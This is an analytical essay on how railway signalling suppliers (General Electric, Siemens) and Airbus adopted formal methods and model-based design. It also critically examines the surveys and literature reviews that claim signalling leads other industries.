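General Electric's signalling division in Florence and Siemens's in Britain both made equipment of the highest safety grade, under the same European standard that applied in Paris, and both worked for years with outside specialists in formal methods. General Electric ended up generating its train protection software from diagrams and testing it, and used proof only experimentally. Siemens used proof to sign off interlocking data for one metro abroad, but on British lines it still used proof alongside conventional testing.

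### From code to diagrams

General Electric's engineers had written their train protection software by hand, but in 2007 the company decided to generate it from models drawn in Simulink and Stateflow, two connected design tools. This approach is called model-based design. In Stateflow, an engineer draws the states a system can be in and the arrows between them, each with a condition. The tool can simulate the drawing, and a code generator can translate it into C. According to Rizopoulos and colleagues, it helped that people in the company already used Matlab, the software family that includes both tools.

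*Lessons Learnt from the Adoption of Formal Model-Based Development* (Ferrari, Fantechi and Gnesi, 2012) describes the change, which took four years and three projects. On the first project, the engineers used a model to agree the requirements with the customer, but they still wrote the software that went into service by hand. The second system had about ten times as many features, and the company generated all of its application logic. The new checks were only partly ready, so the engineers relied on ordinary code testing for much of the work. They first used the whole process on the third project, a train protection system for Metrô Rio, the Rio de Janeiro metro.

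Stateflow had no formally defined meaning. Suppose two arrows leave the state "running normally", one leading to a lower speed limit if it is raining and the other to braking if the signal ahead is red. If both conditions are true, Stateflow follows whichever arrow it tests first, and it tests arrows of the same kind clockwise from near the top left corner of the state's box. An engineer who moved an arrow to tidy the drawing could therefore change what the train does. Ferrari, Fantechi and colleagues (2010), in *An industrial application of formal model based development*, report that the company required conditions that could never be true together, such as "raining and the signal is not red" for the first arrow. It adopted more than 40 modelling rules, many adapted from the car industry, and then added restrictions like this one. The rules and restrictions together gave the semi-formal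 notation an exact meaning.

### Checking code that nobody wrote

The other difficulty was that the code generator was not certified. An error in it could put a fault into the program even if the model was right, so the engineers needed evidence that the program behaved like the model.

They got it from back-to-back testing, running the same scenarios on the model and on the generated code and comparing the results. They added scenarios until every decision in the model had come out both true and false. If the same tests left part of the code unused, the generator might have added something that was not in the model, and somebody had to explain the difference.

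Tests cover only the values that somebody tries, so the engineers also used abstract interpretation. A tool works out the range in which each value in the program must lie and looks for operations that could go wrong within that range. Suppose a program divides by *d* − 10, where *d* can be anything from 0 to 100. The divisor lies between −10 and 90, which includes zero, so the tool warns of a possible division by zero. If another part of the program keeps *d* at 20 or more, the warning is a false alarm. Once the engineers give the tool the narrower range, it calculates a divisor between 10 and 90 and the warning disappears.

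General Electric ran the tool twice for this reason, first with wide ranges and then with narrower ones based on the first results. Ferrari and colleagues found the full procedure worthwhile only for generated code, which has a repetitive structure, because hand-written code varied too much in style. When the tool gives no warning, the result is a kind of proof, because it holds for every input. It shows only that the program will not crash through errors such as dividing by zero, and does not show whether the train will brake in time.

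### Metrô Rio

Rio's metro runs mostly in the open, and its trains slide when they brake on wet rails. The driver can press a rain button, which makes the system lower its target speed to 40 km/h when the train approaches a platform. The engineers split this requirement into four parts. One module detects that the driver has pressed and released the button quickly enough, another activates the rain function if the train is standing still, and a third lowers the target speed if the train is outdoors. The first module also lights the button's icon. The whole system had 438 such requirements, which the engineers modelled in 13 modules with about 150 state machines.

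Ferrari and colleagues compare the result with an earlier train protection project.

| | Earlier project | Metrô Rio |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 12 | 13 |
| Lines of code | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Errors found | 114 | 33 |
| Hours spent finding and correcting them | 105 | 16 |

Errors fell from 9.5 per module to 2.5. The drop per line of code was much larger, but part of it came from the new design making the program longer. The earlier project was also model-based, so the table reflects the extra rules and clearer structure rather than a switch from hand-written code. The team had also gained experience between the two projects.

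The engineers estimated that modelling took 30 per cent longer than writing code by hand, but that verification took about 70 per cent less time. If coding takes 100 hours, modelling adds 30, so the new process saves time overall if the old verification took more than about 43 hours, since 70 per cent of 43 is 30. Safety-critical software usually needs more checking than that, so the saving is plausible. This calculation excludes the four years of research that made the process possible.

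The generated code was also slower, taking four times as long to run in the first experiments. If each cycle took 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1, a train at 90 km/h would travel up to 7.5 metres further before the computer applied the brakes. General Electric solved the problem with faster hardware.

The company tried Simulink Design Verifier, which can prove properties of a model, and found that it could handle about 95 per cent of the requirements for single modules, at half to a third of the cost of testing them. Even so, Ferrari and colleagues wrote that the company needed further analysis before making proof part of its process. *Formal Methods for Railway Systems* (Basile, ter Beek and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the engineers involved, describes formal verification at Metrô Rio as a side activity.

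### What pushed General Electric, and how far

Drawing on an account by General Electric's engineers and their academic partners, Rizopoulos and colleagues list five factors that helped the company adopt formal methods. The account dates from 2006, so the factors explain why the company began modelling but not what it later did in Rio.

The engineers credited their academic partners first. The collaboration became closer during the move to generated code, when a university researcher worked inside the company without responsibility for its deadlines. Ferrari and colleagues think that occasional contact would not have been enough, and that an employee with products to deliver could hardly have done the job. They were the academic partners, but the company's former engineers also credit the universities, alongside European regulation, in their 2026 retrospective.

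General Electric had time to experiment because its products took a long time to reach the market. The market was also changing, and during the project the company expanded from Italy to countries including Sweden, China, Kazakhstan and Brazil.

The company also felt pressure, even outside Europe, to comply with the standards of CENELEC, the European body that publishes EN 50128. General Electric did not have to certify the Rio system under the European standard, but it aimed to do so because buyers elsewhere accepted that standard. Compliance did not require proof, however, since EN 50128 also accepts modelling and testing.

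The last factor was that customers wanted rigorous, formal specifications, and a precise model could meet that demand without a proof of the program. General Electric therefore adopted formal methods about as far as its customers and the standard called for, which fits the view that operator demand drove adoption. But operator demand doesn't explain why the company hesitated over a tool that seemed likely to halve the cost of checking.

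### Siemens and the Westrace interlocking

In the early 1990s, the industry standard RIA 23 recommended that British suppliers use proof for the two highest safety grades. Pete Duggan, chief engineer at Siemens Rail Automation, recalled in the trade magazine Rail Engineer that most methods available then had no automatic proof and were not ready for industry.

His company, then called Invensys Rail, first tried to prove an interlocking against its safety requirements in 2001, using Prover Technology's tools, supplied through Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The main obstacle was that nobody had written the requirements down precisely, although experienced signalling engineers knew the principles. For example, a signal may clear only if the track ahead is clear. An engineer knows whether "ahead" includes the stretch beyond the next signal, which railways often keep free in case a train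 overruns, but a proof tool needs an explicit definition. The company decided that the approach was not commercially viable because the requirements were vague and the tools were difficult to use.

Several years later, a new version of its Westrace interlocking could hold ten times as much configuration data. Engineers write this data in ladder logic, a notation drawn like a relay circuit, and more data meant more chances of a mistake. By then the company understood how precise its requirements had to be, and Prover's tools had improved. The new process also did more than the old one. Engineers wrote the railway's general rules once and entered each site's track plan. The tools then generated the data, the test cases and the safety requirements, and checked the result by proof.

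The company tried this on data for the line from Shrewsbury to Crewe. After setup, the tools generated and checked the data in less than 40 minutes. This prototype treated the line as one interlocking, whereas the real line has three. It showed that the process could work, but Duggan says arguing for its safety was much harder. Siemens kept its existing tools in the chain, so generated data still went through the usual consistency checks before the final proof.

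A third attempt, for a metro outside Britain, got further than the first two although it changed less. Other engineers had already prepared and tested the data conventionally, and the company used Prover's tool only for the final check. After three rounds of conventional testing, it used the tool alone for the fourth and planned to check later changes the same way. Proof could also reveal violations that lasted for a single program cycle, which testers would struggle to find.

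At the time of Duggan's article, probably 2017, Siemens in Britain was using the tool on one interlocking in parallel with the traditional method. It is less clear what happened next. Siemens also worked with Swansea University on checking Westrace programs from 2007 to 2022. James and colleagues report that the first prototype was usable mainly by the people who had built it, while the second was designed for railway engineers and connected to Siemens's own software. They had demonstrated the second in the company's working environment but had not yet turned it into a standard tool. More recently, *Applying Verified Z3 Proof Checking to Ladder Logic Verification of Railway Interlockings*, by Bryant, Setzer and colleagues, one of whom works for Siemens in Britain, refers to a "future verification toolchain". That phrase does not suggest an established practice, though the company may use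 proof on more projects than it has published.

### The cost of changing a process

Both firms worked in the closed domain of signalling, with trains that could stop and a standard that recommended proof. Those conditions cannot explain why Matra used proof to build Line 14's software while these two adopted only part of the method. The contrast is sharper within Siemens. Its French business, inherited from Matra, kept using B, while its British business, inherited from Invensys, was still trying out proof decades after Line 14. The comparison is imperfect because the French business writes train protection programs and the British one prepares interlocking data. But owning a company that had mastered proof was evidently not enough to spread the practice to another part of the group.

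The customers were less alike. Duggan names Sweden's Trafikverket, RATP, New York City Transit and the Stockholm metro as examples of buyers that required proof in their contracts, but not Network Rail, which owns Britain's main lines. Operator demand could therefore still explain much of the difference between Paris and Britain.

Both firms held back from tools that they had already found to work. Duggan thought that few technical obstacles remained and that the major challenge was "people and mind-sets", but adopting the tools also took practical work. General Electric had to change its design rules, tests, documents and even its hardware. Siemens had to turn its signalling engineers' knowledge into exact requirements and justify the new tools to assessors. *Rail Engineer*'s later article on the British tool SafeCap reports that practical, cost-effective automation has "frequently proved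 elusive" in signalling, and *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* cites the initial investment and the need for engineers to learn mathematical notation as obstacles.

A company also has to pay for both conventional checking and proof for a while. If conventional checking of an interlocking costs £100,000 and proof costs £40,000, doing both costs £140,000, so each trial looks like a loss until somebody agrees to drop the old tests. On the overseas metro, that agreement came after three rounds of conventional testing.

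Several suppliers can share the cost of a proof tool, but each company has to change its own procedures and retrain its own staff. The difficulty of changing procedures may also help explain why proof began with SACEM, whose designers had no trusted procedure for safety-critical software to give up. General Electric and Siemens had working procedures and assessors who accepted them. Every established industry faces the same difficulty, so it explains why adoption within signalling is uneven but not why signalling is ahead of other industries.

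### Is modelling a route to proof?

General Electric's experience can also be read more optimistically, as a sign that formal methods spread through model-based design. Programmers who would refuse to learn B will draw diagrams, and once the diagrams have an exact meaning, a tool can prove properties of them. The company had already taken most of these steps when it tried Design Verifier. Ter Beek and colleagues include model-based development among the formal techniques that engineers now combine, and many practitioners in surveys also class Simulink as a formal tool. Ferrari and colleagues cite the aircraft electronics company Rockwell Collins, which translated Simulink and Stateflow models into a formal language, proved properties of them and then generated code.

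Whether this reading is right depends on what companies do after adopting models. Modelling already gave General Electric cheaper verification, fewer errors and a way to meet the standard, so it had less to gain from proof. Basile and colleagues summarise two decades of the company's train protection work as safe modelling rules, evidence that code matched the model, and procedures suited to certification. Proof has a larger part in their account of the company's interlockings. Researchers and the company's safety group extracted models from finished interlocking logic and checked them without changing the design process.

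## What practitioner surveys show, and whom they leave out

General Electric's signalling division and Siemens in Britain are only two suppliers, and their histories do not show how typical they were. To gather wider evidence, two projects, ASTRail and X2Rail-2, sent out three questionnaires. Both projects were part of Shift2Rail, a research programme funded by the European Union and the rail industry. *On the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods in the Railway Domain* (Basile, ter Beek and colleagues, 2018) reported the first questionnaire, and *Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting* (ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues) compared all three.

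| Questionnaire | Whom the researchers asked | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRail | People at a 2017 railway conference for academics and practitioners interested in formal methods | 44 people: 22 academics, 21 from railway companies, one from aerospace and defence |
| X2Rail-2, first | 22 invited experts | 17 people, with on average 10 years in signalling and 9 in formal methods |
| X2Rail-2, second | 500 invited signalling professionals | 86 people, with on average 20 years in signalling |

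The third questionnaire comes closest to a survey of the profession. Of its 86 respondents, 38 per cent worked for infrastructure managers, which own and run the track, 28 per cent for engineering firms and 16 per cent for suppliers. More than half had used formal methods "directly or indirectly". Indirect use could include ordering an interlocking that somebody else had proved, so some of these people may never have written a formal specification. Only about 14 respondents worked for suppliers, where they might have had to build software by proof.

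### What the respondents had used

Of the conference respondents with industrial experience, 61 per cent had applied formal methods to interlockings, the most common application, and about 40 per cent to train protection. The 17 experts also named interlockings most often, followed by onboard software. This ranking fits the closed-domain explanation.

Respondents used formal methods mostly early in development. At the conference, 74 per cent had used them for specification and the same share for verification, but only 31 per cent for generating code and 7 per cent for analysing source code. Among the experts, 69 per cent had used them for software requirements, 63 per cent for design and 38 per cent for coding. The experts' percentages are consistent with 16 answers, so the 38 per cent would be six people, which is very little evidence of how many suppliers build software by proof.

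The conference respondents named the B tools most often, followed by about 40 other tools with only a few users each. Academic and industrial respondents had just five entries in common: the B tools, the Matlab family, SCADE, Petri nets and Monte Carlo simulation. Monte Carlo simulation estimates how a system behaves from many random runs, so it does not provide proof.

It could appear on the list because the researchers had not defined "formal" for respondents. An engineer who had drawn a program in Stateflow or SCADE and proved nothing about it could truthfully answer yes. Ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues describe the industry's understanding of formal methods as "rather liberal" and concede that the missing definition made the results less useful. The figure of more than half from the third questionnaire has the same weakness.

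The researchers also asked what a good tool should offer. At the conference, 86 per cent of respondents chose verification and 73 per cent chose modelling. When asked which qualities they wanted, 75 per cent picked maturity, 45 per cent ease of learning, 43 per cent good documentation and 36 per cent a good fit with the European standards. Only 14 per cent picked low cost. Basile and colleagues infer that the industry is willing to pay for tools that make development cheaper and safer.

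If they are right, the fixed cost of proof matters less than the argument from few suppliers assumes. But a company that had found formal methods too expensive would have little reason to send anyone to this conference, and half the respondents were academics, who tend to use free tools. The 17 experts also weighted cost differently, so even people who know the methods well did not agree on its importance.

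### A margin of error does not cure selection

Basile and colleagues give their results a margin of error of 10.5 per cent at a confidence level of 85 per cent. They did not know how many people apply formal methods in railways, so they assumed 1,000. For a share near one half, the usual formula is

margin = *z* × √(0.25 / *n*) × √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

Here *n* is the 44 people in the sample, *N* is the assumed population of 1,000, and *z* is 1.44 for 85 per cent confidence. The margin of error is 1.44 × 0.0754 × 0.978, or about 10.6 per cent, which is close to the published figure. At 95 per cent confidence, the more common choice, *z* is 1.96 and the margin is about 14.5 per cent.

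The formula measures only random sampling error. It applies only if the researchers picked their 44 people at random from the 1,000, but these 44 had chosen to attend a conference. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 go to such conferences and that 60 per cent of them have worked on interlockings, compared with 20 per cent of the other 800. Then 280 people, or 28 per cent of the 1,000, have worked on interlockings. A survey at the conference would find about 60 per cent and, with the published margin, report a range from 49.5 to 70.5 per cent, well above the true figure. Surveying all 200 conference-goers would remove the random error but still give 60 per cent.

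The choice of population is a bigger problem, because the assumed 1,000 people all apply formal methods already. Even a perfect random sample of them could not show what share of signalling engineers do. Basile and colleagues narrowed the group further by discarding as outliers the later answers of the three respondents (7 per cent) who had no industrial experience with formal methods. That is reasonable in a survey meant to help companies choose a tool, but a measure of uptake would have to include such people.

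The third questionnaire went to a broader group of 500 people, but 414 did not reply. If half of the 86 respondents, or 43, had used formal methods, the share among all 500 could be anywhere from about 9 per cent (43/500), if none of the other 414 had ever used them, to about 91 per cent (457/500), if all of them had.

The true share of users is probably lower than the share among respondents, because people are more likely to answer questions about something they know. If one in ten of the 414 people who did not reply were users, the share among all 500 would be about 17 per cent. If one in four were, it would be about 29 per cent. The replies are not enough to choose between these figures. Even if everyone had replied, the survey would describe only the 500 people on the researchers' list.

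One study did question people who had never used formal methods. In *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Methods Tools* (2021), Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues showed seven tools to nine railway practitioners from one company. The researchers demonstrated each tool for 15 minutes on a finished model, and the practitioners then filled in a standard usability form. The average score was 57 out of 100, between "OK" and "good", and Simulink scored highest with 76.

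Ferrari and colleagues conclude that usability and maturity are not the main obstacles to adoption, and that most tools fit badly into companies' development processes. This agrees with what General Electric and Siemens found. However, the nine practitioners had only watched other people use the tools. Ter Beek (2025) explains in *Models for formal methods and tools* that the researchers also left out SCADE and the tools made by Prover Technology and Systerel because of the licence fees. French and Swedish railways rely on some of those tools for their interlockings, so the study provides little evidence about the products a signalling supplier would be most likely to buy.

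### Counting papers instead of people

Ferrari and ter Beek (2021), in *Formal Methods in Railways*, classified the research literature. From 4,346 search results, they kept 328 papers published between 1989 and 2020. They counted 79 of these, or 24 per cent, as industrial, usually because railway experts had checked the work or because it concerned a real product. Only 18 papers clearly documented the development of a product, and four more were borderline. In 222 papers, researchers worked on an industrial problem in the laboratory.

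Most of the papers offer little evidence on whether the methods are worth their cost. Among them, 134 illustrate a method with an example, 126 report experience after the event, and 44 fall between these two groups. Ferrari and ter Beek found five full case studies, with structured research questions and systematic data collection. They found no controlled experiments, such as giving two teams the same component and asking only one to prove it correct. The papers can therefore show that proof found errors, but seldom how many errors another method would have found for the same money.

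The papers also use the term "formal methods" broadly. A third of them contain no formal verification, and 31 use only semi-formal methods. Semi-formal methods appear in about half of the industrial papers, alone or combined with formal ones. B is the most common language in the industrial papers, used in 17, followed by UML in 14.

The number of papers rose from 17 in 2015 to 33 in 2016. Ferrari and ter Beek attribute the increase to Shift2Rail grants and a new specialist conference, so it is poor evidence that more railways were using formal methods. Industrial papers declined after a peak in 2015 and 2016. Companies may have lost interest, or researchers may have moved on to techniques that were not ready for industry. The methods may also have become routine, since engineers have little new to publish when they prove yet another interlocking. Ferrari and ter Beek mention this last possibility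 but say that a study of research papers cannot confirm it.

Counting papers also gives a classroom exercise the same weight as a product in daily service. Twenty-nine papers cover controllers for level crossings, largely because researchers have long used them to try out new methods. A supplier that installs the same proven program in dozens of cities may publish one paper about it or none.

### Surveys beyond the railway

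Basile and colleagues, as well as Ferrari and ter Beek, cite a survey by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience*, to support the claim that transport leads other industries. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects between November 2007 and December 2008, mostly from people who had worked on them. Transport came first with 16 projects, followed by finance with 12.

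Transport's lead is narrow: four more replies from banks would have produced a tie. The category also includes more than railways. Woodcock and colleagues sent an open invitation to as many communities as they could, and warn that the replies may favour their own contacts. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a shorter account of the same survey by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, says that the survey is not statistical and cannot support general conclusions.

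Respondents reported that formal methods had improved quality in 92 per cent of the projects and lowered it in none. Costs had fallen in 37 per cent and risen in 7 per cent, while respondents for the other 56 per cent reported no effect or had no data. People whose project had disappointed them also had less reason to fill in the form. Only 30 per cent of respondents said that a certification standard applied, so across industries many projects seem to have used formal methods without any assessor expecting them. This may count against the explanation that assessors drive adoption, though railways could be an exception.

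Later surveys have mostly drawn on similar groups of people. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel and colleagues) questioned 130 specialists. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) surveyed professionals in Europe and North America and found that more of them intended to use formal methods, though intention is weaker evidence than actual use. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), researchers approached 56 practitioners, mainly through professional contacts, and interviewed 30, of whom 17 had helped to develop tools they used.

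*A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) reports a surge since 2015 in the use of TLA+, a formal specification language, especially in cloud computing, where engineers use it mainly in early design and debugging. None of these newer surveys measures how much of their software railway suppliers develop with formal methods, and in 2025 ter Beek still relied on the Shift2Rail questionnaires and the 328 papers.

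### The same few projects

Four of the railway studies present Line 14, the Roissy shuttle and Metrô Rio as leading examples: those by Basile and colleagues; Ferrari and ter Beek; Ferrari and colleagues; and ter Beek. Ter Beek is an author of all four, and Ferrari is an author of three and also co-wrote the main study of Metrô Rio. General Electric did not build the Rio software by proof, so the only shared examples of software built that way are Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle, which both came from the same French business.

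Examples also pass from one review to the next. *Software is infrastructure* takes most of its railway references from a single survey by ter Beek and co-authors, and repeats the example of a signalling product on more than 100 metro lines. A reader who sees this example in several places may think several people have checked it.

Many people who write about successful projects also make or sell the tools. Lecomte and colleagues all work for ClearSy, the company behind Atelier B. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek and colleagues, 2024), which is available on Atelier B's website, collects success stories and testimonies from companies and openly argues that formal methods are important.

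Company reports on formal methods may each be accurate but together give a misleading picture, because companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure. Suppose companies try formal proof on 20 projects and half succeed. If they publish eight successes and one failure, readers will see a success rate of 89 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

Published sources describe a few failures. Lecomte and colleagues describe a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics to derive circuit designs from formal specifications. The result passed the product tests, but there was no market for the technology. Engineers thought the notation too complex, one model went through 190 iterations, and the work needed ClearSy's best people. ClearSy also abandoned a way of describing whole systems in Event-B without refinement, which it had used in preliminary studies of platform doors for RATP. A trade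 magazine described an unsuccessful 2001 British trial by the supplier Siemens many years later, at the start of a story about tools that eventually worked.

Some successes also go unreported because, as Basile and colleagues acknowledge, important applications may be confidential and the people working on them may not attend conferences. The published record therefore probably exaggerates how often proof succeeds, but it may understate how widely companies use it.

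### How much signalling software is formally developed?

Several people who know the industry well think formal methods are not widely used. Lecomte and colleagues were describing industry as a whole when they wrote that industrial uses are still exceptions, but Boulanger, an assessor of railway software, also writes that formal methods, though booming, remain marginal in terms of lines of code. Ferrari and colleagues consider adoption by companies "rather limited". In *Formal Methods: From Academia to Industrial Practice*, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) see many individual successes in the software industry but no real change in how it works.

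But Alstom's Urbalis 400 is more than an isolated example, since it accounts for more than 100 lines and a quarter of the CBTC market. Lecomte and colleagues also report repeat business. ClearSy's second system proof for the New York subway took half the effort of the first, and Paris has since adopted the approach for all its new automatic metro lines. Alstom has used its data checker on more than 20 metro and tram lines, and SNCF planned to check new interlocking data with similar tools for ten years. These accounts are more valuable than another report of a first trial because repeat customers have seen what the first order achieved, and because Bicarregui and colleagues had found very few published accounts of second uses.

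The Urbalis figure comes from a company that sells the tool. Ter Beek instead describes the use of B as an "industrial scale analysis" of the system. Both descriptions can be true, since engineers built a separate model of the system as well as the B software.

Formal methods can also have a large share of a market but a small share of its code. In the typical train protection program that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the final B models contain 45,000 lines, about 29 per cent of the total. Programmers wrote the other 110,000 lines by hand, for functions that are not critical to safety. If Urbalis 400 had the same proportions and every supplier wrote the same amount of code per railway line, its proven part would make up 0.25 × 0.29, or about 7 per cent, of all CBTC code. Siemens's B software would add to that, and main-line signalling would need a separate count. The proven share of safety-critical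 code would be a better measure, because code that cannot endanger a train does not need such proof, but nobody has published that figure.

The hundred lines with Urbalis 400 all result from one supplier's decision to use B, so counting companies instead of lines would give a different answer. The lines are good evidence that the method works as part of a product, but they do not show that many suppliers have chosen it.

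In Paris, suppliers wrote the software in B for four of the seven sets of train control equipment on lines 1, 3, 5, 13 and 14, and either the supplier or RATP applied proof to all seven. Paris is probably near the top of the range in its use of formal methods, and the Belgian interlockings of 2015, whose data were checked by hand, near the bottom. To find out where most railways fall, researchers would have to ask operators for a list of their installations and look up how the supplier had checked each one. The safety cases that assessors receive should record these checks.

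## Aircraft software at Airbus: does railway signalling really lead?

Showing that signalling leads requires comparing it with other industries, so even a complete list of railway installations would not be enough. Aircraft software is the strongest challenge to the claim, because a mistake in it can kill hundreds of people and the aircraft maker Airbus has used formal methods for more than twenty years. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* described the Airbus engineers' first results in 1999, the year after Line 14 opened, and Airbus began giving the tools to its software teams in 2001.

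Aircraft software must satisfy DO-178, an international standard that grades programs from Level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, down to Level E. Developers write high-level requirements for the program, low-level requirements for each small piece and then the code, checking each against the one before. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, put verification at about 70 per cent of Airbus's development costs for such software in 2018. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verification tool of that name, puts the cost of fully certifying a complex Level A system at more than $25 million.

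### Proving one function at a time

Airbus's best-known technique is unit proof, which replaces unit tests. An engineer writes the low-level requirement for one function of a C program as a precondition and a postcondition, much as SACEM's engineers did with Hoare's method. A programmer writes the function, and a tool tries to prove that it meets the requirement for every permitted input. If a function limits control-surface commands to 30 degrees in either direction, testers might try −45, −30, 0, 30 and 45, while a proof covers every command the computer can represent.

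*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Airbus proved properties of significant portions of the A380's Flight Control and Guidance Unit. Slides by Ladier of Airbus show six of these units making up the three primary computers that move the aircraft's control surfaces, with three secondary computers alongside them.

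Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, date industrial use of unit proof to 2002. Correnson (2017), in *From 80% to 99%*, dates its use in place of unit tests to 2005, so the two may be dating different stages. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, stress that unit proof changed only the design phase and the checking of units at Airbus. General Electric and Siemens in Britain had to change much more to use their tools, and both held back.

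Unit proof does not show that the functions work together. If one function returns an altitude in feet and another reads it as metres, each may satisfy its own requirement while the program gives a wrong result. Airbus was developing "integration proof" for groups of functions to catch such errors, but in 2009 Souyris and colleagues wrote that no cost-effective industrial technique could prove a whole avionics program against its requirements.

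Airbus has since applied unit proof to nearly all the C code in some new products. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports on three unnamed products with 3,315 C functions. The developers proved 98.5 per cent of these and tested the rest. They had to complete proofs by hand for only 75 functions, although 336 needed extra statements about what stays true each time a loop repeats. About 60 developers had worked this way, each after 12 days of training, and Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops itself.

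The products also contained 230 routines in assembly language, which unit proof cannot handle. The slides give these as 0.65 per cent of the total, but 230 out of 3,545 is 6.5 per cent, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. With these routines included, Airbus proved about 92 per cent of the total. This is a share of routines, not of lines of code, and according to the slides, developers sometimes split their programs into too many functions.

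### Timing, memory and run-time errors

A flight-control program must also finish its calculations on time. Suppose three tasks share a cycle of 10 milliseconds. If a tool shows that they never take longer than 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds, they always fit, with 1 to spare. Tests reveal only the longest time observed. Airbus uses a tool called aiT, which combines the compiled program with a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on each task's running time. This limit may be too high but not too low. Another tool, Stackanalyzer, calculates a similar limit on the memory each task needs.

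A third tool, Astrée, looks for run-time errors such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage. Like the tool General Electric used in Florence, it relies on abstract interpretation. It is sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but never misses an error of the kinds it covers. Its makers adapted it to Airbus's large control programs. These have a regular structure because engineers draw them in SCADE and generate the C code from the drawings. According to Souyris and colleagues, Astrée raised almost no false alarms on such programs and could analyse 500,000 lines in an acceptable time. The few false alarms that remained still needed work, and in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas insisted on reducing the number to zero, for both safety and industrial reasons.

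According to *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical software, Airbus checked the flight control programs of the A340 and A380 in this way. Such a check shows that the program will not fail through an arithmetic or memory error while calculating the aircraft's response to the pilot, but not that the response will be correct.

Certification credit means that the authorities accept a technique as evidence for one of the standard's objectives, so the developer can drop the method it previously used for that objective. The credit granted varies by technique.

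| Technique | Where Airbus used it | What it establishes | Certification credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit proof | Parts of critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M | Each C function meets its low-level requirement | Yes, in place of unit tests |
| Worst-case timing | Critical real-time programs, aircraft not named | No task exceeds its calculated time limit | Yes, in place of manual analysis |
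| Memory analysis | Critical programs, aircraft not named | No task exceeds its memory allowance | Yes, in place of manual analysis |
| Run-time error analysis | Flight controls on the A340 and A380 | The program contains no errors of the kinds covered | None reported by 2018; part of the process whose plans the authority had accepted by 2020 |
| Code generation from SCADE | Large control programs | Nothing without further analysis | None reported for proof |

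Most of this information comes from Airbus engineers. They have an interest in presenting their methods favourably, but they also had to satisfy authorities that could have refused to certify the aircraft.

### What a proof is worth under DO-178

EN 50128, the railway standard, lists techniques and grades each one. DO-178 sets objectives, such as showing that the compiled program meets its low-level requirements, and lets the developer choose how to meet them. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only as an alternative, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept unit proof. DO-178C followed in late 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, which explains how proof can replace some tests.

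The main difficulty was structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. Engineers use it to find missing tests, missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. The measure no longer applies to a proof, which covers every input, but a proof can still succeed when a requirement is missing. Suppose engineers required only that commands to the control surface above 30 degrees become 30 and commands below −30 become −30. A function that returned 0 for everything in between would meet that requirement, so the proof would succeed, but the aircraft would ignore a command of 10 degrees.

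DO-333 therefore replaces coverage with four other checks, which Moy and Ledinot describe. Developers must show that they have proved every requirement and justified every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. They must show that the requirements are complete, so that every input condition has a required output and every output has stated conditions. This check would expose the gap between −30 and 30 degrees. They must also rule out unintended links between inputs and outputs, and look for code that no requirement calls for. People have to do part of this last check, because no practical tool can find all unreachable code without too many false alarms.

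According to Boulanger, the railway assessor, EN 50128 leaves open what should replace test coverage when a supplier uses proof. For aircraft software, DO-333 specifies which tests a proof can replace and what else the supplier must show. It doesn't recommend formal methods, whereas EN 50128 lists them as "highly recommended" but lets a supplier comply without them. The aircraft rule gives a company a clearer reason to use proof, as long as the tests cost more than the proof and the extra checks.

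Proof cannot replace all testing. DO-178 still requires tests of the program on the real hardware. Souyris and colleagues add that Airbus usually develops flight-control hardware and software almost from scratch for a new aircraft, so software tests also uncover hardware defects. Proving properties of the source code does not rule out errors introduced by the compiler. Airbus first dealt with these by examining the compiled code, and later adopted CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

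The supplement came after formal methods were already in use, just as EN 50128 came after B was in use. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) gives Airbus's experience as one reason those drafting the standard set up a group on formal methods in 2005. It also lists successful use in other industries and growing discomfort with the limits of testing, but does not say whether those industries included railways.

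### Three ways to measure a lead

The survey by Woodcock and colleagues cannot show whether railway signalling leads aviation, because its top category was transport as a whole, which Basile and colleagues describe as "including railways". If five of the 16 transport projects concerned aircraft, railways would have ranked below finance. The later Shift2Rail questionnaires went to people connected with railways, so they cannot rank signalling against aviation either.

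Signalling is well ahead in one use of formal methods, building whole programs by proof. Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle are the best-known examples. The largest B program known to Lecomte and colleagues, a compiler for safety-critical applications, has more than 300,000 lines of generated Ada, though it does not itself control trains. Airbus has reported no whole program built this way. Brahmi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that completely formal development was "still not quite tractable for most avionics software products". Even the 2020 figure of 98.5 per cent is for functions proved one by one. Nobody has published the share of signalling or aircraft programs built by proof.

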